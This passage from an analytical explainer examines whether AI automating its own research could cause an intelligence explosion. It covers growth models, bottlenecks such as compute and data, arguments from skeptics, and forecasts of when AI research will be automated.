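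But that figure is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have raised productivity much more than the early ones. If the first 10 points raised productivity by half and the next 6 raised it from 1.5 to 4 times the original level, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but the last 6 would have added about 18 percent each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is increasing, so their result is weak evidence about late 2026.

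Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a lasting acceleration either. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, training would still cost half as much as before. Progress would be rapid for a while and then stall, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Some programs also have little room to improve. A program that already uses 50 percent of its chips' capacity can at most double its speed.

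### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the example with r = 1.39, each doubling is shorter than the last, and an infinite number of them would take 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. In the model, software quality therefore becomes infinite two months after it passes the tenfold mark. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line (a vertical asymptote) at that point, which mathematicians call a singularity.

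Hardly anyone who works on these models expects this to happen. Ord compares it to singularities in physics, which often mark the point where a model stops working because something it left out has become important. A curve that heads towards infinity can still describe the early part of a process that later levels off, just as exponential growth can describe a young population that will eventually run out of food.

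Ord's more original objection is that the usual equation wrongly implies that all growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. He writes the equation as dA/dt = kA^r, where *r* is the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, and in the worked example both are about 1.39 because β is almost exactly 1. With λ and β half as large, λ/β would still be 1.39, but Ord's exponent would be only about 1.2. A reader who puts a value of *r* from one paper into the other's equation can therefore get the wrong speed.

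Other equations give different kinds of growth. If the speed of improvement is some function f(A), a small improvement dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting value of A to infinity.

If this sum is finite, growth has a vertical asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite. The sum is finite for f(A) = A^1.39 but infinite for f(A) = A × log A. In the second case, a system that starts at 2 reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and more than a million after three. It eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite at every date. Such growth could occur if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number rose, because researchers could use one another's ideas.

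In continuous models like these, only a narrow set of equations produces anything between exponential growth and an asymptote. But real AI development happens in steps, and Ord shows that this makes intermediate growth far more likely.

### Generation time

Generation time is how long one pass through the loop takes, from one AI system to its improved successor. It might be months for a new pretraining run and seconds for a change to a scaffold.

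If every round of self-improvement takes at least a week, only a finite number of rounds can have happened by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can't be infinite on that date, however large the gains become. Growth could still be extremely fast, because each round might square the result of the last.

To reach an asymptote, the rounds themselves have to get shorter. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Chips had been doubling in speed about every two years. Suppose AI systems take over the research needed to keep this going, and they run on the chips they improve. The first doubling takes 2 years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and so on:

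2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The pattern produces an infinite number of doublings in four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, the pattern breaks after the fifth doubling, nearly four years in, and speed then doubles once a month. That is ordinary exponential growth with no asymptote, though it still makes chips about 4,000 times faster every year.

Ord proves a general theorem about such loops. Capability reaches infinity by a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

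- Generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any limit.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 months and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no asymptote however large the gains are. If the *n*th round instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 months, which is only slightly less, the total is finite, and there is an asymptote even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to capability.

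The doubling times in the earlier example can't replace generation times. A loop whose rounds each take one second and double capability has the same doubling time as one whose rounds each take two seconds and quadruple it. If each round brings a bigger gain than the last, doubling times can shrink toward zero while the rounds stay the same length.

In the example of Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a frontier training run can take three months or more. To keep up that pace, a company would need either much shorter training runs or very large gains from each run. Otherwise, most of the progress would have to come from changes to existing models.

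Ord's theorem is a good reason not to expect an asymptote, but it is much less reassuring about danger. The loop with the 1.01 exponent takes about 100 months to complete infinitely many rounds, and the loop without an asymptote could transform the world long before then. Whether an intelligence explosion is possible also depends on how the term is defined. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, which Ord's argument makes very unlikely. Chan and colleagues ask only that years of progress happen within months, which does not require an asymptote.

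### The phases of an explosion

Ord expects generation times to reach some minimum, because even a fully automated developer has to wait for training and experiments. If each round still improves the system by a fixed percentage, progress could go through four phases:

- Human researchers drive steady exponential growth.
- AI does more and more of the research and the rounds get shorter, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
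- Generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
- The system approaches a ceiling, and progress levels off.

An intelligence explosion could end well short of the greatest intelligence that is physically possible. Neural networks might reach their limits while other designs could still do better, so explosions that started from different designs might end at different levels. The systems might also lack data on skills that people rarely write down.

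This makes early measurements hard to interpret. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Capability could be approaching an asymptote, where it would become infinite in a finite time, or the monthly rate could keep rising by 10 points, in which case capability would never become infinite. Growth could also be in the second of Ord's phases, shortly before it settles at a constant rate. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Generation times would show how much further the loop could shorten, which capability scores alone cannot show.

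In July 2026, Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't conclude that it is safe. Even without further acceleration, automation that made research ten times as fast would produce a decade of AI progress every year.

### How a measure can create or hide an explosion

Whether progress looks explosive also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have gained a roughly constant number of Elo points a year, which looks linear. But every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Both descriptions are correct, and Ord argues that there is often no agreed way to choose between them.

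The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same ambiguity. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as *e* raised to the power of the index score, so in their model a straight line on the index is exponential growth in capability. Whether AI progress is "faster than exponential" therefore depends on the scale used.

An asymptote is more robust to a change of scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too. But the asymptote can disappear if the new scale has a maximum. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, then one in 10,000, and by some date makes none. Its average time between failures goes to infinity, while its success rate goes from 99 to 99.9 to 99.99 to 100 percent. Perfect reliability at those tasks would be impressive, but it wouldn't make the system infinitely intelligent.

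METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between failures, so a model that never failed any of METR's tasks would have an infinite horizon, even if it could not learn on the job or have an original idea. The horizon has been doubling faster than it used to. Ord's argument suggests that this may be because models are getting close to perfect on one kind of task, although on a graph it could easily look like the approach to a singularity.

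An efficiency measure can mislead in a similar way. In the growth equation's "explosion", software needs less and less compute to run, so the number of automated researchers keeps growing. Ord calls this a labour explosion, and Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. The equation describes an explosion of intelligence only if adding researchers leads to more capable systems.

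## What could hold the loop back

The growth equation leaves out much of what slows real research. Millions of automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and people might still have to do part of the work. Such a limit could prevent an explosion, so that progress never speeds up by itself. It could also let progress accelerate for a while before levelling off, or only delay the explosion.

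### Compute for experiments

How much a fixed stock of chips slows research depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Automated researchers could substitute for chips by designing better experiments and discarding bad ideas before testing them. But if every good idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of computing power, researchers and chips are complements, and adding researchers alone would help little, just as a taxi company with ten cars gains little from hiring another hundred drivers.

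Whitfill and Wu describe research effort with a standard formula:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here K is compute for experiments, L is labour, γ is the weight on compute, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and a company gets 1,000 times as many researchers but no new chips. Research effort rises 266-fold if σ is 2 and 32-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and adding more researchers could never take it past double.

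When σ is below 1, a shortage of chips stops the loop unless each discovery makes the next one so much easier that even a fixed team of humans would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, the shortage doesn't stop it, and the outcome depends on whether *r* is above 1, as before.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, and these companies did. But frontier models also grew, so if a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a frontier training run, the price of one experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. In that case, companies spent a growing share of their money on the input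 that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

| Data used | σ if total compute is what matters | σ if experiments must grow with frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements. Whitfill and Wu regard the results in each column as qualitatively similar. That overstates the similarity of the 0.89 estimate, which is on the other side of the threshold from the rest of its column.

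The data are too weak to decide between the columns. The main analysis has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company had the compute to run never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the right-hand column badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 percent of R&D compute and final training runs 10 percent.

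More efficient software doesn't remove the problem, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and frontier runs in the same proportion. The best reply is that researchers can learn to predict how large models will behave from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale gave a reliable answer, a company could run 1,000 tests with the compute needed for one at full scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could plausibly improve the methods.

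Fixed chips could hold back progress even if experiments were free, because some algorithms only pay off in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better pretraining methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. They illustrate the extreme case with

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected ever larger runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have a reason to look for other methods.

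Compute would prevent a software-driven explosion if only frontier-sized experiments were informative and AI never got better at extrapolating from small ones. If AI's extrapolation improved only up to a point, compute would cap the explosion rather than prevent it. Even then, progress would continue at the pace of chip supply, and the world's stock of AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year.

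### Tasks that resist automation

If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, research can never go more than ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. If one percent stays at human speed, the limit is 100 times. These limits come from the earlier formula for partial speed-ups, with the time for the automated work set to zero.

The limit of ten assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relaxes this by letting extra work on one task partly make up for less work on another. If *h* is the share of tasks that only people can do, the most that research effort can grow is

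(1/*h*)^(1/(1−σ)),

where σ now measures how well one research task can replace another. With *h* at a tenth, the limit is 10 if σ is zero and about 370 at Tadepalli's value of 0.61. Either way it is a fixed limit only if *h* is fixed. If AI keeps taking over part of what remains, the limit keeps rising, and progress can keep accelerating even though people never leave the process entirely.

For that to happen, the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of research it gets out of each chip both have to grow fast enough. If AI only took on more tasks, the same chips would be spread over more work. If it only became more efficient, the tasks left to humans would limit the pace. Tadepalli expresses each as a return that must exceed 1, much like *r*, and estimates 3.45 for the share of tasks (95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in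 49 percent of the simulations.

Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, so the tasks that resist automation may matter less than the number of automated researchers the chips can support. I would not rely heavily on this result, though its direction is interesting.

The task estimate comes from METR's time horizon, which covers self-contained tasks that a program can score. The estimate assumes that each advance in AI will remove the same proportion of the remaining human work. That assumption would fail if choosing research directions turned out to be the last few percent of the work and AI struggled to take it over. The model also leaves out compute for experiments.

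*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) considers hardware as well as software. Better software helps design better chips, which run more automated researchers, and the extra economic output pays for more research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Ord's argument about generation times is a reason not to take "infinite" literally, and the simulation assumes that every software task can be automated. But Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues caution that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much they would slow the rest.

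Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration alone at roughly 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The loops most likely to work are also the slowest, because they depend on factories. Tasks that still need humans would cap an explosion if the set of them stayed fixed, but would only delay it if the set kept shrinking.

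### Data and answers that are hard to check

Chan and colleagues report that internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Automatic checks avoid this problem in mathematics, coding and much of AI research, but in biology feedback may have to come from slow and noisy experiments.

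Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most improvements in algorithms were really improvements in data, and another that most algorithmic improvements let models learn more from the same data. Some gains from data come only once, such as those from filtering bad pages out of the pretraining text. Practice tasks for post-training are easier to keep producing, and AI can help design them.

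If there are too few checkable answers, the loop might continue but improve a narrower range of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI optimise algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. An AI company's training methods could therefore improve faster and faster while its models' ability to run a clinic improved no faster than before. This might not last, because a narrow system could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with the broad abilities too.

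A shortage of data is thus unlikely to prevent acceleration in work that a computer can check. It could limit how far the acceleration spreads beyond that work, or delay progress elsewhere until experiments supply the missing data.

### Training runs that last months

If each new model takes three months to train, a company that trains one model at a time can produce four a year. To fit three years of progress at today's pace into one year, each model would have to improve on the last by as much as models now improve in nine months.

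The company could shorten its training runs, but a one-month run uses only a third of the compute of a three-month run on the same chips. To reach the same level of ability, the software would have to be three times as efficient, which takes about seven months if efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. The company would also be tempted to keep the run long and train a better model. It could also get around the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training. Chan and colleagues say that it is unclear how far either shorter runs or post-training can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much long runs would slow the loop.

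Long training runs limit the loop's speed. They rule out infinite growth, for the reasons Ord gives, but years of progress could still happen within months if each run brought a large enough gain.

### Self-sustaining acceleration

These limits can act together, so it helps to have a single test of whether the loop is strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues call a loop a self-sustaining acceleration when AI can make progress speed up without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

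The test asks what happens to the rate of improvement when software becomes 1 percent more efficient. There are two effects:

- Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Call this effect *a*.
- Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. If 1 percent more efficiency raises capability by *b* percent, and 1 percent more capability raises the rate of discovery by *c* percent, this effect is *b* × *c*.

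Acceleration is self-sustaining if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

For example, if *a* is 0.2 and *b* × *c* is 0.6, the total is 0.8 and progress fades. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *b* × *c* rises to 0.9, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. A shortage of chips or human judgement would lower *c*, so a total that is above 1 today could later fall below it.

By the estimates in the previous section, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised research productivity by an average of at most 9 percent, less than the 15 percent needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI has not reached that threshold but may be getting closer.

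The 15 percent threshold is uncertain because it depends on the assumption that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that estimate, their formula gives a threshold of about 7 percent, which Anthropic would already have passed if its staff's reports of a fourfold gain were accurate. But research effort may also be growing much faster than before, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew fivefold a year and efficiency still tripled, the threshold would rise to about 23 percent.

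Tadepalli's simulations also depend on the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing that rate alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether one occurs, more than knowing everything else in the model. AI companies could supply much of the missing data by publishing how much compute they use to train each AI model.

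### Chollet's argument from the environment

Some skeptics reject the whole idea of a mind improving itself. In 2017 François Chollet, who later proposed measuring intelligence by learning efficiency, published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes its summary. Chollet holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argues that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation, and that at present "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". If he is right, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve much less than people expect.

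That December, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural control over their surroundings. MIRI answered that this is a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human, and that the civilisation of 2017 would have looked like magic to people in 1517.

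The chimpanzee comparison supports MIRI, since chimpanzees could live in the same surroundings as people for a very long time without building a civilisation. The comparison with 1517 arguably supports Chollet, because human brains have hardly changed since then and nearly all the difference is in what people have accumulated. But accumulated knowledge and tools don't have to come from humans. An AI system inside a company starts with much of civilisation's written knowledge and has chips, other agents and experiments to learn from. It can also improve its surroundings by writing better tools.

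Chollet's argument is therefore strong against a mind that improves by thinking in isolation, but much weaker against an automated research organisation. The part of it that holds up is that learning takes feedback from the world, which could cap or delay an intelligence explosion but doesn't make one impossible. More recently, the journalist Derek Thompson quoted Chollet as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and can't do any job from 2022 from start to finish. That is evidence against full automation today, but acceleration could become self-sustaining while AI still needs supervision.

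### AI as normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, but over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing steam engines with electric power until they rearranged their factories around the assembly line, about 40 years later.

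Narayanan earlier told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to this pattern. Narayanan (2026) was slightly more cautious in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July. There, Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as the example of something that could cause one.

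In the transcript published in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan accepts that companies could achieve self-improvement in the lab but denies that much would follow automatically. Self-improvement could mean a system that tries many small changes and keeps the ones that work, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search" (an automatic search for good training settings), or it could mean replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers. He thinks it could soon make models much faster and more efficient, because a computer can check those things, but not more creative, because nobody knows how to test creativity. People also understand a problem better as they work on it and are better at solving it the next day, which present AI systems can't do. Narayanan presents these ideas about creativity as hypotheses.

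Some evidence supports their view. In a test that Kapoor helped run, reviewers rejected both papers that agents wrote on open research questions. The mathematical results since July make the gap in creativity look smaller, although a human found the promising combination of ideas for the Riemann proof. Even without much creativity, a system could find many of the small improvements behind most AI progress.

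Narayanan also argues that self-improvement wouldn't automatically produce superintelligence, because many limits lie outside the lab. A cancer drug needs clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years, and chaos makes it impossible to forecast the weather precisely a year ahead. Such limits are a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine, but an AI system doesn't need to cure cancer to design a better AI system. An AI company also doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adapt, since it can use a new model in its own research almost immediately.

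Narayanan and Kapoor's essay could be right even if it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, as the LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* suggests. Slow adoption can hold back the loop in an important way, by limiting revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if progress still depends on more compute, even minor obstacles to selling AI will slow the revenue that pays for that compute. Local opposition can also block data centres, as it did for at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

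## Forecasts of when AI research will be automated

Any date for automated AI research depends on how strong the forecaster expects those limits to be. It also depends on what exactly the date is for, because forecasts often run three events together:

- AI replaces the best human AI researchers. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* calls this milestone the superhuman AI researcher: a system that matches the best person in the field, works faster, and costs so little that a company could use it in large numbers.
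- AGI arrives, under whichever definition the forecaster uses.
- An intelligence explosion compresses years of AI progress into months.

Fully automated AI research, accelerating progress and AGI do not guarantee one another. Progress could slow even after research was fully automated, it could accelerate while people still did part of the work, and an AGI of median human ability might not replace a single AI researcher.

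The wording of a question alone can change a forecast by decades. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for AI that could do all tasks, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

Company statements can be hard to interpret. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes this as unlikely and tries to restate the prediction precisely enough to test. OpenAI has announced the goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, though this goal is not necessarily a forecast.

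### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simplest method extends METR's time horizon, which has been doubling about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues tentatively conclude that AI will be able to complete months-long AI R&D projects by mid-2028. The time needed to reach a given task length is

D × log₂(target length / current horizon),

where D is the doubling time. Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in September 2026, the figure Huxiu gave for GPT-6 Astra, and a working month is 160 hours. The 21 months to June 2028 allow seven doublings, and 12 × 2⁷ = 1,536 hours, or between nine and ten months of work. A three-month project would come within reach in January 2028. Other starting points and doubling times give quite different dates.

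| Starting horizon | Success rate | Doubling time | Horizon reaches three months of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 50% | 3 months | July 2027 |
| 12 hours, September 2026 | 50% | 3 months | January 2028 |
| 3 hours, April 2026 | 80% | 3 months | February 2028 |
| 70 minutes, September 2026 | 80% | 3 months | November 2028 |
| 12 hours, September 2026 | 50% | 7 months | October 2029 |

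The 40-hour figure is the working week that The Information reported for Astra. The two 80 percent figures also conflict. Todd (2026) gives 3 hours in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and Huxiu gives 70 minutes, although the later figure should be longer.

All these dates depend on the doubling time staying constant. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, because developers had made fast gains by scaling up reinforcement learning, which they could do easily only while it used a small part of their compute. METR's November results, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, show little sign of that slowdown so far.

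The trend could also get steeper. Some forecasts by the AI Futures Project assume that each doubling takes less time than the last, even before AI speeds up research. One of the forecasters said in a LessWrong discussion with Jacob Hilton that this assumption rests mainly on conceptual reasons rather than the existing data.

Another assumption is that METR's tasks are a good guide to AI research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons seem to be a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. Horizons on the two kinds of work therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, which is equivalent to 16 to 18 months of progress at the current pace.

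Even a perfect extrapolation wouldn't show when AI will replace researchers, because nobody knows how long a horizon that would take. The AI Futures Project used to face this problem with an easier milestone, the automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80 percent horizon required for it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At three months per doubling, that moves the date forward by only about five months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges a worse problem, which is that there may be no finite horizon that is enough.

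### "AI 2027" and its revisions

Scenario forecasts try to include factors that trend lines leave out, especially the effect of AI on its own development. In the best known, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

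Their forecasts moved later, then earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI slipped from 2027 to about the end of 2029. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would put the scenario's 2027 events between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent. By April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in the August update the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

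The largest change came on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50 percent chance before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

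| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up from each point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported gains in researchers' productivity, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

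### How much rests on one estimate

The biggest influence on the November update was METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and its guess that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4 percent.

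Lifland and colleagues updated the full model by discarding the simulated futures that did not match the new factor. This treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. If METR's findings were five times as likely when the true factor was at least 1.7 as when it was lower, someone who had given a factor that high a 4 percent chance should raise that to only about 17 percent. A good reply is that the old model didn't deserve that much trust. Lifland and colleagues list possible reasons it was wrong, but they reached no firm conclusion about which was responsible.

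METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were only 1.3. If AI still accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration, it would contribute a factor of about 1.2, which is much less remarkable. The other methods provide only limited independent support because they also rely on recent capability trends, Anthropic's figures or researchers' self-reports.

凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Kokotajlo as saying that AI-driven acceleration is about five months ahead of *AI 2027* if METR is right. But in its own grading, the group had found that measurable progress was behind the scenario. AI may be able to speed up research at a lower level of capability than the scenario assumed, or the estimated speed-up may be too high. The November dates make automation in 2027 a serious possibility, but the argument that it will probably happen then depends heavily on a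 measurement that outsiders have not repeated at any other company.

### Group forecasts and their record

Combining many people's judgements can cancel out individual errors, but not errors that everyone shares, such as trusting the same faulty measurement. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. That date is an early possibility rather than a median forecast, and it refers to superintelligence, which requires a broader set of abilities than AI research does.

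Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32 percent on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem in about 2054.

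AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they predicted would take six months took between six and 18. This record gives good reason to distrust forecasts of late dates for abilities that a computer can test. It is weaker evidence about when AI will replace researchers, since most of it concerns benchmarks and revenue. Forecasters were also generally right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

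### What AI researchers expect

The interviews by Field and colleagues help explain why researchers disagree, but they don't provide a median date. The 25 participants were seven researchers at frontier AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But in 16 interviews, participants cited technical limits, most often compute, as a reason to doubt explosive growth.

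The study also combined two of the events that forecasters need to separate. It defined an intelligence explosion for participants as exponential growth in AI capabilities and, past a certain point, a process that "no longer requires human intervention". This definition excludes two outcomes that a participant could reasonably expect: rapid acceleration with people still involved, and full automation without acceleration.

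Part of the split between company researchers and the more skeptical academics may be cultural. People at the companies discussed the subject regularly at work, and one described seeing earlier arguments about AI's limits proved wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion could make someone look like a crackpot. Both groups may be biased. People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, and those companies have to impress investors. Academics remember decades of failed promises and may not see the newest systems.

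Some milestones participants named have since arrived. One wanted to know when AI would reach a 40-hour time horizon, which they thought might take five more doublings. Roughly 14 months later, METR reported a horizon of about a working week. Participants also mentioned discoveries of new algorithms and a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would predict now.

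Outsiders might not see the decisive progress when it happens. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release.

### Why the same evidence fits opposite forecasts

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together company researchers, officials, academics and forecasters in July 2025. In their account of the workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four ways automation could develop:

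- Explosion: AI takes over a growing share of the work, its contribution multiplies productivity by 10, then 100, then 1,000, and faster progress soon removes the remaining obstacles.
- Fizzle: automation keeps increasing, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off.
- Fixed bottleneck: AI automates some jobs completely, but the jobs it cannot do set the pace.
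- Expanding work: AI takes over existing jobs, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work.

All four can look similar in the early stages. For example, the share of Anthropic's research that AI does with only high-level supervision has risen rapidly. Someone who expects an explosion will see AI quickly taking over the work, while someone who expects a bottleneck will reply that Anthropic automated the easiest part first, so rapid progress only means reaching the hard part sooner.

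Failures are just as ambiguous. In 2025, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Skeptics took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while optimists blamed the software tools. Astra's score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that the optimists were largely right about that obstacle. But skeptics can now cite research taste as an obstacle without contradicting themselves, because they never claimed that every obstacle would last.

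Evidence could still settle the disagreement, but the best of it may come late. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder that rises from engineering to experiments, then ideas, then strategy. Full automation requires AI to handle strategy, but there may be little sign of progress there until shortly before AI can do it. They suggest watching how quickly AI moves from one rung to the next.

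### Observations that should change a forecast

Some results would be more informative than another high score on a coding test:

- METR could repeat its assessment at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A similar speed-up would support the 2027 dates, while a much smaller one would suggest that Anthropic is unusual or that the estimate was wrong.
- Agents could answer unpublished research questions well enough to satisfy experts who don't know that an AI wrote the papers. That should move forecasts earlier, because it would show progress in the work where agents have failed most clearly. Repeated failures by new models with ample time and compute should move them later.
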